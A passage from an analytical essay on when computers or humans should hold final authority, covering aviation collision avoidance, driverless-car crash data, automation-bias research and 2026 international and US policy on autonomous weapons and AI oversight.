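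*Machine Failing* (2024) traces the Vincennes and Patriot disasters partly to the way the military bought and developed software. That explanation is plausible, since the faults in the query device and the Patriot's criteria existed before either crew saw a target. But outsiders cannot examine most of the technical evidence. Britain published a six-page summary on the Tornado, and the Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriots is classified.

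Even less evidence is available on the recent cases. The claims about Lavender come mostly from unnamed officers and an army defending its conduct. The descriptions of Maven come largely from officials who use it, and the details about Minab from leaks. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the school by 8 July 2026, more than four months after the strike.

No army has published the figures needed to estimate *c*, the share of the computer's errors that reviewers correct, or *w*, the share of its correct proposals that they reject. An approval rate would not be enough, because if reviewers approve 999 of every 1,000 proposed targets, the software may be very accurate or the reviewers may barely be checking them. To tell the difference, someone with access to better evidence would have to recheck a sample of both approved and rejected targets.

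## Systems in which the computer has the last word

When an airliner's collision-avoidance computer issues a climb instruction, the crew must follow it, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to descend. This rule and several other arrangements that favour the computer are the strongest evidence against giving a person final authority everywhere, because they have saved people who would probably have died if a person had made the decision.

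### A command that pilots must obey

The computer is part of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works without any help from the ground:

1. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second and calculates how soon each could come too close.
2. At cruising height, it announces "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the closest approach, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft.
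3. If the danger remains at about 35 seconds, it commands a climb or a descent. The computers on the two aircraft exchange messages, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

Each crew's command is safe only if the other crew obeys its own, so a crew that overrules its computer makes the other crew's correct response dangerous. If each crew independently went the wrong way in 5 per cent of encounters, both aircraft would climb or both would descend in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 per cent of encounters.

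This happened near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet. The table is based on *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
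| 43 | Controller orders a fast descent | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb, climb"; the pilot pushes the nose down | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the crew starts down two seconds later |
| 33 | Co-pilot says TCAS wants a climb; instructor answers, "He is guiding us down" | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
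| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. The instructor commanding the Tupolev trusted the controller, who had less information than the computer. The controller had noticed the conflict too late and told the crew to look for the Boeing on their right when it was coming from their left.

The instructor's choice had some justification. The controller had spoken first, and the BFU found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. It also blamed the Swiss air navigation company for letting one controller work alone at night. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even when it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

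The Boeing's crew followed TCAS's commands, and the system made things worse by commanding them to descend faster while the Tupolev was also descending. A later version of the software is better at detecting when two aircraft are moving the same way, and reverses one of the commands.

### Recovering a fighter from a dive

TCAS relies on the pilots to fly the manoeuvre on most aircraft, so it can't help a pilot who has passed out. Hard turns in a fighter can cause this by draining blood from the pilot's brain. Pilots also lose their bearings or concentrate on a target for too long. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the US Air Force's research laboratory.

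The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the system rolled it upright and pulled up at about five times the force of gravity. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. The system flies the recovery only when the path is about to come within a set margin of the ground, and then returns control to the pilot.

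Fighter pilots often fly low or dive on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore gave preventing a crash a lower priority than doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, specifies that the system should act only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. It waits until after the point when a pilot who was awake and aware of the danger would normally have pulled up.

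The trade site Defence Blog notes that a pilot can also cancel the recovery. Auto GCAS therefore has control only if the pilot doesn't cancel it, or is unconscious and can't.

SOFREP, a military news site, describes one such rescue. A student pilot lost consciousness, and his F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet while his instructor called on him to recover. The system pulled the jet up at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, at most about eight seconds before it would have hit the ground.

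The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because it includes one more rescue. Counting a save requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy if the pilot was an unconscious student but harder if the pilot might have pulled up half a second later. Neither total shows how often the system intervened unnecessarily or failed to prevent a crash. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind, but that is the developer's own estimate.

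### Limits that pilots can and cannot push through

Computers can also restrict a pilot who is alert and in control. On Airbus airliners with electronic controls, the computers normally enforce *hard limits*, which keep the aircraft from stalling, banking beyond 67 degrees or exceeding 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the controls. The Boeing 777 and 787 have *soft limits*, which make the controls heavier as the pilot approaches a stall or a steep bank but let a pilot who uses enough force go further.

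The argument for hard limits is that they let a pilot react faster. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest climb the aircraft can safely make, without having to feel for the edge of a stall. The argument for soft limits is that designers can't foresee every emergency, and a pilot may prefer damaging the aircraft to crashing it.

Supporters of soft limits can cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out of the dive at about 5 g, which damaged the aircraft, and then landed it. A limit of 2.5 g might have prevented that recovery. But hard limits would probably also have prevented the roll that started the dive.

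Hard limits can do harm if the sensors are wrong. In 2008 false readings led the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 to push the nose down twice in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back on his stick, but the aircraft did not respond at first. On Air France 447, by contrast, the computers removed the stall protection when they lost reliable data, and the pilots stalled the aircraft.

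Fatal accidents are too rare to show which kind of limit is safer. The Airbus A320 and A330 and the Boeing 777 all belong to the generation of airliners with about one fatal accident per ten million flights. If one kind of limit prevented a fifth of those accidents, there would be two fewer crashes in 100 million flights, and chance alone could easily produce or hide a difference that small.

### A pilot who meant to crash

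On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 deliberately flew it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The aircraft's hard limits did not stop him because he commanded only a normal descent. According to Code7700, a pilots' site that quotes the official report, the captain left the cockpit, and about half a minute later the co-pilot changed the selected altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, and the autopilot followed the new setting.

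The descent lasted about ten minutes. According to the BEA, the co-pilot kept the door locked and ignored the controllers, the intercom and the knocking. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors to keep hijackers out, and the captain could not get in. BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) shows that the co-pilot had made similar altitude selections on the previous flight, which did not affect its path because the aircraft was already descending.

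The ground-proximity alarm sounded 25 seconds before impact. An automatic pull-up might have saved the passengers, but only if the co-pilot could not cancel it. The F-16's designers let the pilot cancel its automatic pull-up because they assumed that the pilot would want to live. For such a system to stop a suicidal pilot, an airline would have to take the override away from every pilot.

An automatic pull-up that nobody can cancel could easily kill more people than it saved. Suppose an airline pilot deliberately crashes once in 200 million flights. To save lives overall, the system would have to cause fewer than one equally deadly crash in 200 million flights, including flights on which its map or altimeter is wrong. It would also have to allow for emergencies such as the 2009 landing on the Hudson River, when the crew had no engine power and had to land where there was no runway. Nobody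 could demonstrate such reliability in advance. The BEA looked for a remedy in the system of medical checks for pilots, which relied on them to report their own illnesses between examinations.

Germanwings therefore shows that human authority can itself be the danger, but not that airlines should give the computer final authority over every descent.

### Brakes that do not wait for the driver

Cars offer a fairly direct comparison between a computer that warns and one that acts. In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund, used police records to compare crash rates. She found that cars with a collision warning alone ran into the vehicle ahead 27 per cent less often than cars with neither a warning nor automatic braking. Cars with both systems hit the vehicle ahead 50 per cent less often.

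Out of 100 such crashes, about 73 still happened when the car only warned the driver, and about 50 when it could also brake by itself. The difference may partly reflect which models had which system. However, other vehicles hit the cars with both systems from behind 20 per cent more often, perhaps because these cars braked more suddenly.

Most automatic brakes still let the driver cancel them by pressing the accelerator or steering. This keeps final authority with the driver, but drivers can also cancel the braking by mistake, as the driver in Key Largo did. Automatic braking helps mainly because drivers don't have to approve it first.

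### Driverless taxis and their human baseline

Automatic brakes act for a second or two, while a driverless taxi's computer makes the driving decisions for the whole trip. Waymo, the American company with the longest public record, has remote staff who can send a car guidance when its software has low confidence in what to do, but they don't watch each car and intervene as a safety driver would.

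*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most detailed independent comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. All three researchers work for the IIHS, which paid for the study. The paper is a preprint and has been submitted to a journal.

Comparing the two sets of crashes was difficult because companies had to report any contact at all, while people report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers read the description of each driverless crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it. For the human baseline, they divided police-reported crashes in the same urban areas by the miles people drove there. They excluded motorways, which the driverless cars didn't use.

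Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. In the table, a ratio of 0.32 means 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile.

| Crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Waymo hit the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
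| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The interval for cyclists is so wide that the cars could be much safer or much more dangerous for them than human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent below it in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes, so the true reduction there could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 58 per cent.

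Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but only a very large error would remove the overall difference. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes instead of 64. The researchers rejected 308 other Waymo driverless crashes as too minor, and they would have to have been wrong about 139 of them, or 45 per cent, to make up the difference. Across all companies, only 16 per cent of the rejected crashes had any sign of police involvement.

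Waymo's own researchers, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), reached a similar conclusion in a peer-reviewed paper. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and compared Waymo's cars with a human baseline matched for vehicle type, road type and location. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). Injury crashes with cyclists and pedestrians were also significantly less frequent, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

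Insurance claims can be compared without interpreting crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison that Waymo made with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the general driving population. It did almost as well in a fairer comparison with drivers of new cars that had modern safety features.

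Waymo has since extended its analysis to more than 270 million miles, through June 2026. It reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, which implies that its cars had about 185. The company chose the method and supplied the mileage, so these newer figures need an independent check.

### What the taxi record leaves out

All these comparisons concern one company. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that other operators do not have to publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. A company with a poor record would have less reason to volunteer its mileage.

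*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) includes the other operators by comparing types of crash instead of crash rates. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal. The result was similar without Waymo, but the interval ran from 0 to 45, so the evidence about other companies is weak. The method also can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

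Crashes involving driverless cars are less likely to injure someone partly because many of the cars are empty. About half of Waymo's cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside. Jang found an injury in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes he compared and 66 per cent of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the first figure to 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about two-fifths of the gap. Having fewer people in the cars does prevent injuries, but that part of the gap doesn't measure how well the computer drives.

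Even 50 million miles are too few to compare fatal crash rates. Teoh and colleagues would have expected about 1.1 fatal crashes at the human rate. They found none, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a one in three chance of having none.

The human baseline includes drivers who were drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, so the studies don't compare Waymo with a careful driver. They also don't compare it with the same car under human supervision. People supervise reliable automation badly, so a supervisor might have prevented few of the 64 crashes and caused others by taking over needlessly, but nobody has tested this. The studies show that a car can be safe without a driver, but they don't show that letting a driver overrule it would have made it less safe.

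### From avoiding a collision to choosing a target

These successes depend on conditions that have little to do with the computer's capability. Nearly everyone agrees that aircraft should not hit each other or the ground, and that cars should not hit people. There are often only seconds to act. Failures are also easy to recognise, and for cars there are enough of them to count. A bad braking decision leaves a dent, a police report or an insurance claim, and engineers can use thousands of such cases to improve the software.

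Selecting targets for an attack has no agreed aim, because the two sides want opposite results. Even lawyers on the same side disagree about who counts as a fighter and how many civilian deaths an attack can justify. More accurate sensors cannot resolve these disagreements.

Armies also get far less feedback. After an air strike, nobody may ever establish whether the dead man was a fighter. If he wasn't, an army that relies on its software's classification will record the error as a success. To produce anything like the IIHS table, researchers would need an independent count of wrongful killings and a comparable count for the same kind of attack when humans make the decision. The enemy will also try to deceive the software, which drivers seldom do to other cars.

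The argument from speed applies to some weapons. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and everyone on board wants it stopped, so automatic defence has much in common with TCAS. But the Patriots in Iraq faced far too few missiles for anyone to measure their errors as precisely as Waymo's. The argument doesn't apply to a program that lists people to kill over the following weeks, because those decisions aren't urgent.

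Auto GCAS is a better model for software that stops attacks than for software that starts them, because it can interrupt a pilot's actions but never selects anyone to attack. A similar program for weapons could block a strike on any building that recent images or public records identify as a school, even after an officer had approved the strike. If the program blocked a strike by mistake, the army would usually only miss a target, as it would after an officer's mistaken veto, unless the program could also block fire at incoming missiles.

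## Rules and design measures meant to keep people in control

When a person keeps final authority, designers and regulators can try to help that person catch more of the computer's errors. Kahn and colleagues recommend training, better design and better procedures to reduce automation bias. Researchers have tested several such measures, mostly in small experiments. Some help a good deal, while others also make people reject correct advice more often.

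### Remedies that researchers have tested

An autopilot usually shows a mode change with a small label, which pilots often miss. In *Good Vibrations* (1999), Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter gave flight instructors a device that vibrated on the wrist when the automation changed mode without a command. These instructors noticed more of the changes, and noticed them faster, than instructors who had only the usual display, even while busy with other visual tasks. The vibration signals that the mode has changed but not what the new mode will do. It would probably not have helped the nine Boeing 747 pilots who looked at the label for the wrong mode and did nothing.

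The evidence for having pilots practice manual flying is weaker. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Short-haul pilots, who land much more often, flew more precisely than long-haul pilots. But the two groups also differed in other ways, and the researchers didn't assign anyone extra practice. There seems to be no experiment on whether more hand-flying helps pilots notice the automation's errors.

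Rehearsing failures works better when pilots can't predict them. In a 2018 experiment, Landman and colleagues trained one group of airline pilots on a predictable series of faults and another on varied faults that came without warning. The second group coped better with a new fault that surprised them. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) also tested training with failures, teaching 24 people to run a simulated plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail in training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it might, though they still checked too little.

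Employers can also plant failures during real work, as airports do when they insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see. This might help because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a simulated baggage search by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30 per cent when only one bag in 100 did. But people who expect more targets also raise more false alarms, so planted failures may increase both *c*, the share of errors corrected, and *w*, the share of correct decisions overruled.

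Cameras that watch the driver have a large measured effect on drowsiness. Michael Fitzharris and colleagues (2017) found that lorry drivers had 66 per cent fewer fatigue events when an alarm sounded in the cab, and 95 per cent fewer when their employer was alerted as well. One of the researchers worked for the camera's manufacturer. The drivers had no automation to supervise, so these figures don't show how much a camera raises *c*, and no study seems to have measured that. A camera can't detect whether a driver understands what she is looking at, as the crashes on Victor's test track showed.

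Making people commit to a judgement before they see the advice reduces how often they follow wrong advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar designs on 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). All three designs gave people a reason to think before accepting the AI's answer. Together they reduced overreliance compared with showing the answer and an explanation, but people liked the most effective designs least.

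Recording a judgment before seeing an AI's advice can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own finding first agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong. If an AI is right 19 times out of 20 and a reviewer becomes more sceptical of all its findings to the same degree, she will reject 19 more correct findings for every additional wrong one she rejects.

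Showing people how uncertain a system is can help them decide when to doubt it. Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested 59 drivers in a simulated automated car in snow, and showed some of them the car's level of confidence that it could keep driving. These drivers took over faster when they needed to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that an AI's confidence scores helped people judge when to trust it but didn't make their final decisions more accurate. One reason is that a low confidence score is little help to people who find the same cases difficult. The display also has to be accurate, and NORAD's was wrong when the moon rose in 1960.

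### Oversight that exists only on paper

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that assess defendants or welfare claims. His argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) runs as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can spot an algorithm's mistakes and correct them.
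2. Experiments show that people usually can't do this reliably.
3. The requirement nevertheless reassures the public, so agencies can adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that they could not otherwise defend.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to be overseeing it.

The second step is too general. People catch some kinds of error well, and the best remedies above improved their performance. An agency could therefore reply that it will test its overseers before deploying the system and drop it if they fail. Green largely accepts this, and proposes that agencies should have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and then obtain public approval, before they use an algorithm. It is still unclear whether such tests can be realistic.

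A test needs enough errors to show how often reviewers miss them. If reviewers catch all of 30 planted errors, the agency can be about 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than one in ten. But if the software is wrong in only 0.5 per cent of real cases, a test with 30 errors at that rate would need 6,000 cases, or 2,000 hours of work at 20 minutes a case. The agency could plant an error in every tenth case and need only 300 cases, but Wolfe's results suggest that its reviewers would then catch a larger share of errors than they would in real work.

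Even an imperfect test would give Green's critics a specific claim to defend. If an agency's reviewers miss half the errors when errors are common, the agency can hardly claim that they will do better when errors are rare. The test would also show how many correct decisions the reviewers overrule, which a count of caught errors leaves out. Green's objection applies most strongly to rules that require only a person's presence, without evidence that the person can intervene effectively.

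### What the weapons experts agreed

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026, after more than a decade of discussion, its group of government experts on autonomous weapons adopted by consensus a set of elements for a future agreement.

The experts' report treats a weapon as autonomous if it can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without its operator intervening. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that this wording might also cover sensors and software that only feed information to a weapon. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the definition depends on a system's capabilities rather than its designers' intentions, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. An air-defence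 battery with an automatic mode therefore seems to count as autonomous even while its crew approves every shot.

Delegates also argued about an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". An observer writing in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews reports that Pakistan, the Red Cross and others feared an army could define the group by a profile, such as people in khaki carrying long objects, and let the machine choose among them. They did not get the wording they wanted, "group of specific targets", but the chair put on record that the exception covers only a group the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If the machine chooses within a category, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

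The report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks comply with the law. Earlier drafts put judgment first, and the United States led the push to reverse the order. Egypt objected that a state might then claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device. Ireland and Norway won an added sentence requiring people to work out what measures the law requires and carry them out, however they exercise control. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

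The final text lost several safeguards. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethics among the cuts, and blames states including Russia and the United States. The South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo reported that, according to The Washington Post's anonymous sources, a requirement for a person to review targets selected by AI was also cut. A draft that Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to keep would have ensured that only a person could change a weapon's targets and mission. France later listed limits on such changes among the missing elements, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

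Losing predictability and reliability may matter more than losing the review. Limiting a weapon to one valley for one hour makes sense only if the commander knows roughly what it will do there. A mandatory review could easily have become a formality, and people had approved the strike on the school in Minab. The chair pointed out that the report still requires armies to be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects. But no delegate described a requirement to show that operators can recognise and stop a wrong attack.

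### Two more years of talks

Campaigners wanted the convention's review conference in November to give states one year to negotiate a binding protocol. Reuters (2026) reported that around 100 countries favoured binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference instead gave the experts a mandate to produce an instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to Anews, the experts are to recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

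Russia's delegate gave three reasons for opposing new restrictions at a preparatory meeting in September:

- The existing law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI.
- Such weapons have advantages that could reduce the harm war does to civilians.
- States should decide for themselves how people control their weapons.

The United States also argues that existing law is enough, according to a March Reuters report in ThePrint. In September, its delegate wanted more time to work out how that law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. Before the November conference, Washington proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to KCLU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*. In earlier rounds, Israel also argued that existing law is enough and said autonomous weapons could be more precise than soldiers.

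The claim about existing law is partly right. The law of war forbids an army to attack civilians, whether a person or a machine selects the targets. But it does not specify how often an operator must be able to catch a machine's mistakes, or how an army should measure this. A binding treaty would fill that gap only if it included such a standard, so for this purpose an agreement's content matters more than whether it is binding.

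In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, but the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block one. Supporters of a treaty could move the talks elsewhere, as happened with landmines in the 1990s. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, although over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. Negotiating outside the convention might therefore produce stronger rules that still influence states that don't join, but those states would have no duty to comply.

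### American policy and the nuclear statement

The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the new text was still not public in late September, so the 2023 edition is the latest public version.

That edition lets a commander exercise judgement when she decides where and when to release the weapon, so no one has to be present when it attacks. It comes closer to requiring demonstrated ability, since developers must test weapons realistically, and operators must have training, a display they can readily understand and a clear way to switch the weapon off. But the directive sets no minimum share of wrong attacks that operators must stop. It also covers weapons rather than planning software, so a program like Maven that only proposes targets seems to fall largely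 outside it.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden of the United States and Xi of China affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It rules out a computer that launches by itself, but leaves open how much a president may rely on a computer's warning and how long he should have to question it. The false alarm Stanislav Petrov received in 1983 would have been just as dangerous under this rule, because people already made the launch decision.

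### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic, a supplier to the Pentagon, refused to let it use the AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He accepted partly autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be necessary for defence.

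The Pentagon argued that the law and the armed forces, not a contractor, should decide how the military uses its tools. This is a reasonable objection to letting companies write military policy, but it doesn't address Amodei's claim about reliability, which the two sides could have tested. The government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

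Anthropic's limit would have kept a person in the decision to attack, but it did not specify how well that person had to perform. An officer who approved every target proposed by Maven, which already included Claude, would have complied as fully as one who checked each target against a new photograph.

### Civil software, cockpits and cars

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and some medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject the output and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

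Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than a person's presence, but it does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest protection, since training about it did not reduce errors of omission in Skitka and colleagues' experiment on crews. The Act generally requires two people to separately confirm a match made by some systems that identify people from biometric data. If each person really checks alone, this may help more than a second crew member did in that experiment.

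The human oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act were due to begin in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported in July. The Act excludes military systems and leaves most requirements for cars and aircraft to separate rules, so Article 14 will not govern most decisions in which a computer can kill within seconds.

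Manufacturers and airlines have been interested in letting one pilot fly the cruise while the other rests, but aviation regulators have asked for stronger evidence that this is safe. A study published in 2025 by EASA, the European regulator, concluded that with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The risks it identified included the pilot flying alone falling asleep or becoming ill, the resting pilot being groggy after waking, and the loss of a colleague who cross-checks.

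EASA requires those who want to remove a pilot to show what the remaining pilot could do, rather than assuming that one person with full authority is enough. This requirement doesn't prove that a second pilot catches most errors, and all three people in the Asiana cockpit missed the falling airspeed. But two-pilot crews have an excellent record, and it makes sense to ask for evidence before giving up a safeguard that has been part of that record.

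UN Regulation 171 sets common rules for cars that the driver must supervise. It applies in Europe, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States. The car must monitor the driver's attention and warn a driver who looks away for about five seconds, with stronger warnings if she doesn't respond. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 140 metres in five seconds. The operator in Tempe looked down about six seconds before the impact, so a five-second alarm would have sounded about one second before it. Earlier alarms might have kept her from watching television, and preventing such distraction is probably the rule's main benefit.

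Approval under Regulation 171 checks that the car detects inattention and issues the warnings. It does not require a trial, like the one on Victor's test track, that tests whether ordinary drivers can intervene when the system makes a mistake.

UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves on motorways until they ask the driver to take over, relies less on the driver. The car normally has to give at least ten seconds' notice before it starts to stop itself. Some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took longer than that to take over in non-emergencies, but the car must stop safely even if the driver never responds.
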